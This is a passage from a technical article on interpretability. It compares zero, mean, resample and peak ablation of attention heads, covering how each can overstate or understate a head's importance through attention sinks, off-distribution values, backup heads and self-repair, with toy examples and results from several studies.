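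Mean ablation doesn't avoid this. Since $\delta$ averages to zero,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|a\|^2 = \|\mu\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\|\delta\|^2$$

so the average vector is shorter than a typical output unless the output never varies. In the extreme case of a head that outputs $u$ for half the texts and $-u$ for the other half, the average is zero, and mean ablation changes the length exactly as much as zero ablation does. Resample ablation preserves the typical length of the head's own output. The length of the total can still change, because the substitute may point in a different direction relative to the other contributions.

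This rescaling follows mathematically from the ablation, but it is unclear how much it adds to a real ablation effect. One head among hundreds usually supplies a small part of the total length, so rescaling should matter more when researchers ablate many heads at once. It can also offset some of the damage, which makes it one source of self-repair. A researcher could measure its share by fixing each normalisation step's divisor at its value from the intact run and checking how much of the ablation effect disappears. Li and Janson's figures include any harm from rescaling but don't isolate it.

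### Later heads that attend to the wrong tokens

Later heads compute their queries and keys from the residual stream, so a missing constant can change where they attend. Let $b$ be a vector that the ablated head normally adds at every position, and let $x_j$ be the rest of the residual stream at position $j$. Leaving out normalisation and the division by $\sqrt{d_h}$, and writing $M$ for $W_Q^\top W_K$, a later head's score for attending from position $t$ to position $j$ is

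$$(x_t + b)^\top M (x_j + b) = x_t^\top M x_j + x_t^\top M b + b^\top M x_j + b^\top M b$$

The terms $x_t^\top M b$ and $b^\top M b$ are the same for every $j$. They make no difference to the attention weights, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the softmax unchanged. The term $b^\top M x_j$ does depend on $j$. It is a fixed preference for some tokens over others, and it disappears when the researcher zeroes the first head. (In models that rotate queries and keys according to their position, the other two terms can vary with $j$ as well.)

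For example, suppose $b$ normally lowers the score of every punctuation mark by 2. Removing $b$ multiplies each punctuation mark's attention relative to non-punctuation tokens by $e^2$, or about 7.4. The later head then copies mostly from commas and full stops, and the model may lose information that didn't come from the ablated head.

Researchers can test whether changes in later attention patterns contribute to the drop by holding those patterns fixed, as Olsson and colleagues did. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) compares this method with ordinary zero ablation. The method first runs the intact model and records every attention weight, then zeroes the chosen heads in a second run that uses the recorded weights. Changes to later queries and keys therefore have no effect, but later values still come from the altered residual stream. The two methods gave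 similar results.

This is direct evidence that disturbed attention patterns did not cause much of the damage in that study. But the test doesn't separate over-penalisation from lost information, because if the ablated head normally helps a later head find the right token, the recorded weights preserve that help too. Later MLPs also still receive the altered residual stream.

### An average that the head never outputs

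Mean ablation is safest when the average resembles an output that the head really produces. In toy case B, it doesn't. The head outputs $+1$ or $-1$ equally often, the later part of the model squares that number, and the target is always 1. The intact model is again always right. With a constant $c$ in place of the head's output, the model outputs $c^2$ and the loss is

$$(c^2 - 1)^2$$

The average of $+1$ and $-1$ is 0, so zero and mean ablation are identical here, and both give a loss of $(0-1)^2 = 1$. Resample ablation substitutes $+1$ or $-1$, both of which square to 1, so its loss is 0. The best constant is also $+1$ or $-1$, with a loss of 0.

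| Replacement | Loss in case A | Loss in case B |
|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 0 | 0 |
| Zero | 101 | 1 |
| Resample | 2 | 0 |
| Mean | 1 | 1 |
| Best constant | 1 | 0 |

In case B, the model doesn't use the sign of the head's output, so losing the sign doesn't hurt performance, and the whole drop under mean ablation is over-penalisation. Resampling causes a larger drop than mean ablation in case A and a smaller one in case B, so a researcher can't choose the milder of the two without knowing what the later layers do with the head's output. The best constant never causes a larger drop than the other three methods, as a later section proves.

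Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, derives a condition under which the mean is the best constant. The work concerns single units in feedforward networks, but the algebra also describes the toy cases. If the logits are an affine function of the replaced value $a$ (a multiple of it plus a constant), and the measure is the squared change in the logits, the best constant is the mean. Its cost is

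$$\mathrm{Var}(a)\,\|w\|^2$$

where $w$ holds the weights that connect the unit to the logits. Case A meets this condition. The variance is 1 and the weight is 1, which gives the loss of 1 in the table.

Case B doesn't meet this condition, because squaring is not affine. For such cases, Asiaee approximates the loss around each real output by its slope and curvature and finds the constant that minimises the approximation. This constant can differ from the mean, since outputs where the loss curves more steeply get more weight. But the approximation is only reliable for small changes. In case B the slope is 0 and the curvature is the same at both outputs, so the formula gives the mean, 0, even though the loss is higher there than at any other value between $-1$ and $+1$.

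Pochinkov and colleagues found similar cases in a real model. In RoBERTa, which fills in missing words, they show a neuron whose values cluster around two peaks, neither at zero. They suggest setting each neuron to its most common value, which they call peak ablation. When they ablated a random half of the attention neurons in Mistral 7B, its next-token accuracy fell from 60.1% to 51.3% with peak ablation, 49.7% with mean ablation and 48.0% with zero ablation. In a vision transformer, the three methods did not differ significantly.

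These small differences suggest that averages that fall between clusters are not a major source of damage in most neurons. Such averages may be more common in whole heads, because a head's output is a vector of perhaps 64 or 128 numbers, and the vectors can form separate clusters even if the distribution of each number has a single peak.

Pochinkov and colleagues explain their results with a working model in which ablating a neuron causes two kinds of loss. Removing the neuron's information causes the same loss whichever constant replaces it, while the "noise" the constant adds causes more loss the further the constant lies from the neuron's usual value. Their experiments measure only the total loss, so the noise term is an interpretation. Case B fits this model because the mean lies halfway between the head's two usual values, as far from both as a value between them can be.

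### Heads that rest on the first token

A head's attention weights must sum to one, so it always has to attend to something. When they have little to copy, many heads put most of their weight on the first token, a pattern called an *attention sink*. *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Gu and colleagues that over 70% of heads do this. Whether zero ablation overstates such a head's importance depends on what the head outputs while attending to that token.

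One answer is that it outputs almost nothing. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) relies on earlier findings that the first token's value vector is close to zero. Numbering the first token 0, the head's output before the output projection is then approximately

$$\sum_{j=0}^{t} \alpha_{t,j} v_j \approx (1 - \alpha_{t,0}) \sum_{j=1}^{t} \tilde\alpha_{t,j} v_j$$

where $\tilde\alpha_{t,j}$ are the weights on the other tokens, rescaled to sum to one. If 95% of the attention goes to the first token, the head's output is only 5% of what it would be if the same pattern covered the other tokens alone. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) likewise describes the first token as part of a gate that can switch heads off.

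If a head outputs zero on most tokens, zero may be a more typical input to the later layers than the mean. Suppose a head outputs 0 on nine tokens out of ten and 10 on the tenth. The later part of the model outputs 1 if the head's output exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and the target is the intact model's output. The mean is 1, so mean ablation makes the model output 1 everywhere. This is wrong on nine tokens out of ten, for a mean squared loss of 0.9. Zero ablation is wrong only on the tenth token, for a loss of 0.1. Resampling is wrong when exactly one of the original and replacement outputs is 10, which happens with probability $2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18$, so zero ablation has the lowest loss of the three.

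*On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, a 2026 study of models that handle several kinds of input, argues instead that a small value vector can still matter. Because most tokens attend strongly to the sink, its value acts as a shared bias that the head adds at almost every position. Rotating the outputs of heads towards the direction of the sink's value improved performance. On this account, zeroing a resting head removes a small constant that later layers may depend on, as in case A.

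*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) ablates heads one at a time in Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B and measures accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Ablating the heads that attended most to the first token consistently had little effect on accuracy. Any bias from ablating one of these heads therefore seems to matter little for this exam. The bias may still exist, because a small change in the logits often leaves the model's chosen answer the same.

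Both accounts can be right, for different heads or models. A researcher can tell which one applies to a given head by comparing its average output when it is resting with the variation in its output. If the average is close to zero, zero ablation leaves the head in its usual state on most tokens. If it isn't, later layers may depend on that average.

Zero can also be the least disruptive replacement in a full language model. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) replaces every component outside a proposed circuit. The model's original prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros, 5% with means and 3% with resampled values. The paper attributes zero's advantage to something unrelated to the circuit, so the higher figure isn't evidence of a better circuit.

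### Unfamiliar values and actual harm

A replacement can be unfamiliar even if the head often produces it, because it may not fit the rest of the residual stream. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with a disc. Suppose that a model's internal states have two coordinates and always lie within a distance $r$ of the centre. Two natural states are $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$. If a researcher takes the first coordinate from one and the second from the other, the result can be $(r, r)$, whose distance from the centre is

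$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt{2}$$

Each coordinate has a value that occurs somewhere in the disc, but the combination lies outside it. Resample ablation can cause the same problem by combining a head's output on one text with the other components' outputs on another.

Grant and colleagues also measured such shifts in real models, using three interventions other than head ablation. One adds the difference between two average vectors, another replaces a vector with an approximate reconstruction, and the third swaps a learned part of one vector into another. All three produced vectors that differed from natural ones by more than natural vectors differ from each other.

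Some of these shifts are harmless. If the next layer multiplies its input $h$ by a matrix $W$, and the intervention adds a vector $v$ for which $Wv = 0$, then $W(h + v) = Wh$, so the layer's output stays the same however large $v$ is. Other shifts activate what Grant and colleagues call *hidden pathways*, parts of a model that stay inactive on natural inputs.

They give a small worked example. A network adds up three ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise, and answers "class A" if the total is positive. The third unit computes

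$$\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

The third unit outputs 0 on all four natural inputs, two from each class. Adding the difference between the classes' average inputs, $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$, to the class B input $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ gives $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$. On this input, the third unit outputs $0.5 + 0.5 - 1 + 0.5 = 0.5$ and the other two output 0, so the network switches to class A entirely because of a unit that no natural input activates.

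The same thing could happen when a researcher ablates a head. If a later unit was inactive throughout training, training could not correct what it adds to the output. An unusual replacement value that activates the unit could damage the prediction or, by luck, improve it.

*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) studies how often this happens in language models. Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways in four models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B, and made sure the pathways were inactive on all the test prompts. They then altered internal vectors to change the models' answers, and switched the planted pathways off to see which of the successful changes had depended on them.

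One of their tasks was to continue sentences like "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". In this task, the changes that had worked through a planted pathway tended to lie closer to natural vectors than the other changes did, so an altered vector's distance from its nearest natural neighbour was worse than chance at identifying them. A researcher therefore can't judge how much harm a replacement does just by measuring how unusual it is.

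Liu and Chen had more success testing the later layers. They keep each later MLP neuron within the range of activations it has on natural prompts that lead to the same answer, and measure how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. In GPT-2 and Pythia models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful changes depended on out-of-range activity. In an unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did in one subject–verb agreement experiment, where the method had to avoid the directions the model normally uses.

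The low figure is evidence against the idea that unfamiliar values routinely activate hidden pathways, at least in the older models. But Liu and Chen's test is much less reliable when each neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination of values is unusual. They also studied changes designed to produce a particular answer, and these may affect a model differently from zeroing a head.

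Over-penalisation can occur without a hidden pathway. In the soup example, a constant that resembles the output for soup on the stove makes the model answer "warmer" after both sentences. Even if every later neuron worked exactly as it does on real sentences about soup on a stove, the choice of constant would still add 0.83 nats to the loss.

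## How much damage zero and mean ablation do in practice

Zero and mean ablation sometimes give very similar estimates of how much a head matters and sometimes give conflicting ones. In one comparison, zeroing a head cut an internal signal by more than half, while mean ablation slightly raised it. In another, each method cut a model's ability to solve school mathematics problems by about half. The size of the gap depends largely on the part of the head's output that is the same across all test prompts, and on whether the metric can detect the loss of the part that varies.

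### One head, opposite results

The widest disagreement comes from a 2026 forum post describing an experiment on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. The author trained a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites a model's internal vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. These directions are called features, and ideally each responds to one recognisable thing. One feature responded to the second occurrence of a recent word or phrase, the kind of repetition that induction heads use.

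Each of the 2,000 test prompts contained a pair of tokens A B and, a little later, another A. The author ablated the heads of layer 12 one at a time and measured how strongly the feature was active after that layer.

| Layer-12 head | Change under zero ablation | Change under mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | about 0 | +14% |

Head 3 seems to drive the feature under zero ablation, but no head seems to under mean ablation, and the author gave up the claim. However, mean ablation could easily have given this result even if head 3 did drive the feature.

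Apart from a threshold, a feature's activation is a linear function of the residual stream, $f(x) = w \cdot r(x) + b$, and the head's output $a(x)$ is one term in $r(x)$. Suppose that the average $\mu$ comes from the same prompts and the same position as the measurement. Leaving out the threshold and the layer's MLP, the two replacements change the average activation by

$$\Delta_{\text{zero}} = -\,w \cdot \mu, \qquad \Delta_{\text{mean}} = w \cdot \left(\mu - \mathbb{E}[a(x)]\right) = 0$$

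Mean ablation doesn't change the feature's average activation, however strongly the head affects the feature. Every test prompt contained a repetition, so the average output of a head that detects repetition would still indicate one. Wang and colleagues therefore chose not to average over the task's own prompts.

The 57% could come from head 3 detecting repetition, or from a constant amount that the head adds to the feature in any text. Replacing the head's output with its average over sequences without repetitions would help distinguish these. If head 3 detects repetition, that average lacks the signal, and the feature should become much less active.

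Mean ablation can still lower a feature's average activation if the feature is active on only some of the prompts, because the threshold then makes the average depend on how much the head's output varies. This may be why ablating head 6 lowered the activation of a second feature in the same experiment by about 30% under both methods.

These results all come from one layer of one model. They were reported in a first post by a single author, who warned that the effect sizes came from one run. They show that the choice of replacement can reverse a conclusion, but give little evidence of how often that happens.

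### Five heads, similar results

Zero and mean ablation have nearly the same effect on the five Llama-3.1-8B heads that matter most for mathematics. Besides the GSM8K result above, *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* compares the two methods on plain arithmetic and on the average of four general tests. The changes are in percentage points, with standard deviations over four random samples of problems.

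| Test | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −40.6 ± 6.8 | −36.3 ± 5.9 |
| Arithmetic | −60.2 ± 4.3 | −55.4 ± 9.4 |
| General tests | −1.0 ± 0.8 | −1.0 ± 0.5 |

Mean ablation reproduces about nine-tenths of the drop on both mathematical tests. A separate study of arithmetic in this model had already identified two of the heads that the method finds, and showed that one tended to attend to the first number in an expression and the other to the second. A constant output can't carry information to later layers about whether the first number was 47 or 52, so the large drop under mean ablation is unsurprising.

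The small gap is more convincing because of how the researchers chose the heads. They zeroed many sets of heads, measured accuracy each time and used a regression to estimate each head's share of the damage. This selection favours heads for which zeros are especially harmful, so if it has any effect, it should widen the gap between zero and mean ablation. Still, four samples with standard deviations this large can't rule out a gap of ten points.

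The ranking of heads can stay the same across ablation methods even when the sizes of the effects differ. Yin and Steinhardt first compared function vector heads and induction heads using mean ablation. They report that their findings held when they used zero ablation instead, and when they replaced each ablated head's output with that of a different, randomly chosen head. The last replacement is harsh because the later layers receive a vector that another head produced. A conclusion that holds under all three methods probably doesn't depend on a peculiarity of any one of them, though this supports only the ranking of the two groups, not any particular figure for the damage.

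### Two heads or several dozen

Small differences per head can add up when researchers remove most of a model. García-Carrasco and colleagues removed most of GPT-2 small for each of three tasks, one of which was completing acronyms, such as predicting "O" after "The Chief Executive Officer (CE".

Zero ablation could shrink the model by only about 20% before its accuracy collapsed. Mean ablation produced a model that was 33% smaller and answered every validation prompt correctly. This model kept all the MLPs but only 2 of the 144 heads. Over five runs, models of this size averaged 99.9% accuracy, about 9 points better than the full model.

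The difference between these two results is larger than it looks from the percentages. A layer of GPT-2 has $4d^2$ parameters in its heads and $8d^2$ in its MLP, where $d$ is the width of the residual stream. The percentages exclude the vocabulary matrices, so the heads hold a third of the parameters counted, and a 33% reduction removes nearly all the heads. If the 20% reduction under zero ablation came entirely from heads, it removed about 86 of them and left about 58.

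Most of those 58 heads can't be there to provide information about the next letter, because in the smaller model two heads are enough to bring that letter to the end of the prompt. Each of the other 142 heads contributes a fixed vector that is the same for "Officer" as for any other word. So the task doesn't need their information about the particular acronym, but it apparently needs many of their average outputs.

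García-Carrasco and colleagues attribute this partly to off-distribution values and partly to heads that support the circuit without being part of it. In the acronym task, for example, heads outside the known circuit pass on information about position. All the prompts follow one template, so the third capital letter is always in the same place. Mean ablation therefore preserves this information, while zero ablation removes it.

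That loss is over-penalisation if the question is which heads identify the letter. But it should count if the question is how the model finds the third word in ordinary text, where the position varies and a head has to compute it. Mean ablation over a single template makes such a head look useless because the position is the same in every prompt.

Zero ablation was also less consistent, with repeated runs at the same threshold producing models of different sizes and accuracies. The heads that remained after zero ablation generally matched the circuits from earlier manual studies less well than those that remained after mean ablation. However, this comparison is not an independent test, because researchers had used mean ablation to find at least one of those circuits, the one for sentences like the Mary and John example.

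### What makes the gap wide or narrow

In these three cases, the gap is widest where the behavior being tested depends heavily on the constant part of the heads' output. The Gemma feature depended on head 3's average contribution, and the acronym circuit depended on position signals that were the same in every prompt. The gap is small for the mathematics heads in Llama, which mostly supply information that changes with every problem.

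The number of heads also affects the damage, because zeroing many heads removes many averages from the residual stream at once. But zero and mean ablation can have similar effects even when much of a model's attention is ablated. When Pochinkov and colleagues ablated half of the attention neurons in Mistral 7B, accuracy under the two methods differed by less than 2 points. Averages that point in unrelated directions partly cancel, and the errors from removing them may too.

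A small gap between the zero-ablation and mean-ablation figures is also weak evidence that either is accurate, because both replacements can harm the model's performance, as in toy case B and in Li and Janson's measurements on GPT-2 small.

### What happens to other abilities

Ablating most heads in Llama-3.1-8B does not harm a wide range of tasks at once, as it probably would if ablation mainly disrupted the later layers. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* reports the effects of zeroing the five mathematics heads, five random heads, or a single head in the second layer. The table gives the intact model's accuracy on six tests and the change in percentage points after each ablation.

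| Test | Intact | Five mathematics heads | Five random heads | One second-layer head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.5 | −40.6 | −6.0 | −77.3 |
| Arithmetic | 85.3 | −60.2 | +0.9 | −85.3 |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 79.3 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −49.3 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 84.1 | −0.8 | −0.5 | −25.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 55.2 | −1.5 | −2.8 | −32.4 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68.0 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −44.8 |

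Zeroing five random heads has little effect on this model's scores except on GSM8K, so replacing a few outputs with zeros is not enough to break the model. On GSM8K, the average loss is 6.0 points with a standard deviation of 5.8, so some random sets evidently do much more damage than others. GSM8K may be more sensitive than the multiple-choice tests because its answers take many steps, and an error in one can make the final result wrong.

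The mathematics heads do no more general harm than the random ones, partly because of how the researchers selected them. The researchers' search sometimes returned what they call *universal heads*, which affect many tasks at once, and they removed these from the task-specific results. The second-layer head in the table is one of these universal heads.

Ablating more of the selected heads still did little general damage. In one run on GSM8K, zeroing the first head lowered accuracy by 28.1 points and left scores on the general tests unchanged. Zeroing all five lowered GSM8K accuracy by 48.4 points and general test scores by 1.1. For swearing, zeroing a single head cut the number of profanities the model produced on request by 81.8%, nearly as much as the 85.4% cut from zeroing five.

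A single general test can miss broad damage. Zeroing another universal head in the second layer lowered GSM8K by 77.2 points and HellaSwag by 47.8, but MMLU by only 0.2. If MMLU had been the only control, this head would have looked specific to mathematics.

A large drop on one benchmark can also be mistaken for a general loss of knowledge. In the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, zeroing one first-layer head lowered MMLU from 60.4% to 23.7%, about the score expected from guessing among four options. The same ablation lowered GSM8K by only 1.3 points and slightly raised the score on ARC-Challenge, which is also a multiple-choice test of factual questions. The researchers suggest that the head supports a question format rather than a body of knowledge. If so, the model can still represent what the questions mean but has lost a way of giving the answer.

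### Losing what the text says

Gema and colleagues tested retrieval in Qwen3-8B and five other models with NoLiMa, a benchmark that hides one relevant sentence in a text of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The question shares few or no words with the hidden sentence, so the model has to understand that sentence to find the answer. The researchers scored each head by how much its output raises the logit of the right answer when the head attends to the hidden sentence, then ablated the highest-scoring heads.

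Their measure was ROUGE-L, which Gema and colleagues compute as the length of the longest sequence of words that the model's output and the correct answer share in the same order, divided by the length of the correct answer. On 800 new trials, the intact Qwen3-8B scored 0.401. Ablating the top 5 heads lowered this to 0.321, and ablating the top 50 lowered it to 0.000, which means that none of the 800 outputs contained the whole correct answer. Ablating up to 50 random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402.

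Their version of mean ablation averaged only a head's query, so the heads still copied from the text, but roughly equally from all of it. The figures therefore show what happens when these heads can no longer select what to copy. Ordinary mean ablation might do more or less damage.

Several controls speak against a general breakdown:

- On questions the model can answer from memory, such as which country Paris belongs to, and on simple sums, accuracy stayed near its original level.
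- The heads with the most negative scores raise the answer's logit mainly when reading *other* parts of the text. Ablating those had about as little effect as ablating random heads, which shows that large contributions to the right logit don't by themselves make a head necessary.
- Finding a sentence that contains the answer word for word suffered less in all six models than finding one by its meaning, though it did suffer in five of them.

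The first control is limited because its questions are only a few words long. Spreading a head's attention evenly over ten tokens probably changes its output much less than spreading it over 5,000, so the heads may have been less disturbed on those questions. The other two controls use long texts, so they don't have this weakness.

The damage also extended to tests not used to choose the heads. Ablating the same 50 heads in Qwen3-8B lowered accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, where a question combines facts from several paragraphs, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on part of BABILong, where the model tracks an object as people move it around. The results were less consistent in the other models. Across all six models and both tests, accuracy fell by at least 0.10 in eight of twelve cases.

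Overall, the damage seems specific, though it includes a loss of meaning. The ablated model can still recall that Paris is in France, but it has lost much of its semantic expressivity because it can no longer use information from the preceding text.

### What the ablated model writes

ROUGE-L and accuracy don't distinguish a fluent wrong answer from gibberish. If the right answer is "Yuki", an output that names someone else and a row of punctuation marks both score zero. Checking whether a model has become incoherent requires reading its output or using a measure such as perplexity (the exponential of the average loss on ordinary text) or the share of repeated phrases.

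Zeroing a universal head can make a model's output incoherent. With the second-layer head from the table zeroed, Llama-3.1-8B often repeated one sentence of its reasoning on GSM8K. On one set of programming tasks, it answered every task with the same function, which tests whether a number is prime. On another, it printed backticks over and over. These outputs would be poor evidence that the head does mathematics or programming.

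Ablating even this head did not harm every kind of output. The model found rhymes as well as before and produced almost as many profanities on request. The profanity count may mean little, because a model that repeats one swear word also gets a high count. Rhyming needs only a very short answer, so the damage may show mainly when the model has to write at length.

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* compares zero and mean ablation only on the mathematics heads, so the collapse after zeroing universal heads could come from lost information or from the zeros themselves. One universal head in the first layer attends overwhelmingly to the marker at the start of the text, and zeroing it lowered accuracy on one programming test from 68.3% to 0. If the head attended only to that marker, it would output a constant, because the marker's value vector in the first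 layer is the same in every text. The whole drop would then be over-penalisation.

But if the marker's value vector is close to zero, as in many attention sinks, most of the head's output depends on the text, and losing that output could explain the damage. Mean-ablating this head would provide strong evidence for one explanation over the other.

Zeroing heads can also change a model's output in a direction researchers predicted, which general damage would not explain. In *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied five models that answer questions about images. They asked questions with a false premise, such as a question about an object that isn't in the picture, and counted how often the answer assumed the premise was true.

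To find the relevant heads, they replaced each head's output with its output on a neutral question about the same picture. This made the false answer less likely for some heads and more likely for others. They then zeroed these two groups separately while the models wrote full answers to 500 new questions. In all five models, zeroing the first group made false answers less common, zeroing the second made them more common, and zeroing random heads changed little. Disruption of the later layers alone would not explain why zeroing the two groups had opposite effects, or why each effect was in the direction predicted by the earlier replacements.

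Ablation also lowered the quality of answers, at least in some models. Jiang and colleagues built a version that zeroes the first group only when a detector finds a conflict between the question and the picture. In InternVL3-8B, this lowered the rate of false answers from 69.0% to 46.8%, but accuracy on ordinary questions also fell, from 73.5% to 68.8%, and another language model's rating of the answers fell from 2.67 to 2.47 out of 4. In Qwen3-VL-8B, false answers fell from 30.5% to 26.4%, while accuracy dropped by less than 0.1 points and the rating stayed at 2.94. Such small changes in the ratings suggest that gibberish was not widespread, although an average could hide a few badly broken answers.

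## When ablation understates a head's importance

Ablating a head can also make it look less important than it is. This usually happens because other components supply the same information or compensate for its loss, but the replacement value can also keep some of the information the researcher meant to remove. A small ablation effect therefore doesn't show that a head contributes nothing, and reducing every published effect to correct for overstatement would make some estimates less accurate.

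### Two heads that can each do the job

Suppose heads A and B both copy the right name to the end of a sentence, and later layers need only one copy. Say the logit difference between the right and wrong names is 3.0 if at least one head works and 0 if neither does.

| | Head B intact | Head B ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Head A intact | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Head A ablated | 3.0 | 0 |

Ablating A alone has no effect, and neither does ablating B alone, so a scan of single heads would rank both as useless. Ablating both lowers the logit difference by 3.0. Subtracting the separate effects from the joint effect gives the interaction between the two heads:

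$$I_{AB} = \Delta_{AB} - \Delta_A - \Delta_B = 3.0 - 0 - 0 = 3.0$$

The interaction would be 0 if the heads contributed independently. A better replacement value doesn't solve this problem, because the model performs as well without head A as with it.

To reveal the redundancy, a researcher can ablate both heads and then restore one. Restoring either head raises the logit difference from 0 to 3.0. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) calls this an OR gate, and proves that corrupting parts of an intact model cannot recover the whole gate, while restoring parts of a corrupted model can. The reverse holds for an AND gate, where the model needs both heads. Ablating either head lowers the logit difference to 0, but restoring only one leaves it at 0.

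### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues found unexpected redundancy when they mean-ablated all three name mover heads, which copy the right name to the output. The logit difference fell by only 5%. They then searched again for heads that directly affected the output and called the eight strongest backup name movers. Before the ablation, four of these had already behaved much like name movers, while the others copied both names equally or favoured the wrong one.

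Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how the backups take over. In their version of the test, removing the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution to it rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backups at their original outputs lowered the logit difference by about another 0.57, which is good evidence that they provide much of the compensation. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

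Gong and colleagues also propose a way to find unidentified backups. They ablate each remaining head twice, once with the name movers present and once without them, and rank the heads by how much their effect grows. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score that used only the intact model. When they removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the method seems to detect backups for the name movers rather than a general reaction to damage. It requires knowing the primary heads first.

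### How much later components restore

*Self-repair* occurs when later components change their output and make up for an ablated one. To measure it, researchers compare the ablation effect with the head's *direct effect*, which is what the head's output adds to the correct token's logit when every other component stays fixed. If an ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has restored 0.3.

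In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They resample-ablated one whole attention layer at a time and measured every later layer's direct effect before and after.

An ablation can also break later computations, so the researchers expected its total effect to be at least as large as its direct effect. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller. Around the middle of the network, later components restored about 70% of the drop in the logit. Part of this came from a later attention layer that contributed more than before. The rest came from late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the model's top answer but lowered it less after the ablation.

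Wang and colleagues had guessed that backup heads come from dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. Google DeepMind trained this model without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

The 70% figure comes from ablating whole layers on one set of factual prompts, so it is a poor guide to single heads. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) resample-ablated individual heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text from its training data, then repeated the test on other models, including GPT-2 and Llama-7B. Self-repair occurred after ablating many of the heads in later layers, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly, even between tokens for the same head. On some tokens, the rest of the model restored more than the head had contributed, so the correct token's logit rose after the ablation.

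Self-repair is not universal either. Rushing and Nanda informally observe that it doesn't seem to occur when induction heads or heads that attend to the previous token are ablated. They also argue that incomplete repair shouldn't hide the most important heads, because a few heads matter far more than the rest. Researchers are more likely to misjudge heads of middling importance.

### Rescaling and erasing

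Rushing and Nanda identify two mechanisms behind self-repair. One is the rescaling described above: when an ablation shortens the residual stream, the final normalisation step divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. If the replacement has no direct effect of its own, the right token's logit $z$ changes by

$$\Delta z = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right) z - \frac{S}{S'}\, d$$

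where $d$ is the head's direct effect and $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after the ablation. Suppose that $z = 10$, $d = 0.5$ and $S/S' = 1.02$. The logit then changes by $0.2 - 0.51 = -0.31$, so a 2% change in scale has hidden more than a third of the head's direct effect.

On the tokens where a head contributes most, rescaling restored about 30% of its direct effect on average. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as rough, partly because they had to limit each token's share to between 0% and 100% to keep extreme values from dominating the average.

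Zero ablation can cause more of this repair than other methods because it tends to reduce the residual stream's norm the most. For one head in Pythia-160M, rescaling amplified the remaining logits on 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. For another head, zeroing sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head itself had been increasing that logit. Zero ablation can therefore hide a head's contribution as well as exaggerate it. For one head in GPT-2 small, however, all three methods changed the scale about equally.

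The other mechanism involves MLP neurons that normally cancel part of what a head writes. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the correct token's logit, which causes a later neuron to subtract 0.7. Ablating the head also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons in each MLP, the single most helpful neuron restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. Different neurons did this on different prompts.

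The figure of 0.3 correctly measures how much worse the model does without the head, because the head and the neuron together add only 0.3 in the intact model, but it understates how strongly the head itself promotes the right token. The understatement is more serious with backup heads, because the name movers provide most of the support for the right token in the intact model, yet ablation makes them look almost irrelevant.

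### Opposition that exists before the ablation

Recent work on larger models suggests that "self-repair" comes from components that were already opposing the head, rather than from a reaction to damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, had four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict.

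They then varied the strength $\lambda$ of the signal in those neurons. At $\lambda = 1$ a neuron has its normal value, at $\lambda = -1$ it has its value for the opposite statement, and at $\lambda = 0$ it is halfway between. A later component's contribution to the right verdict was approximately

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

where "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the signal. A negative $\gamma$ means that the component opposes the signal, like the neuron above that subtracts 0.7. Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative.

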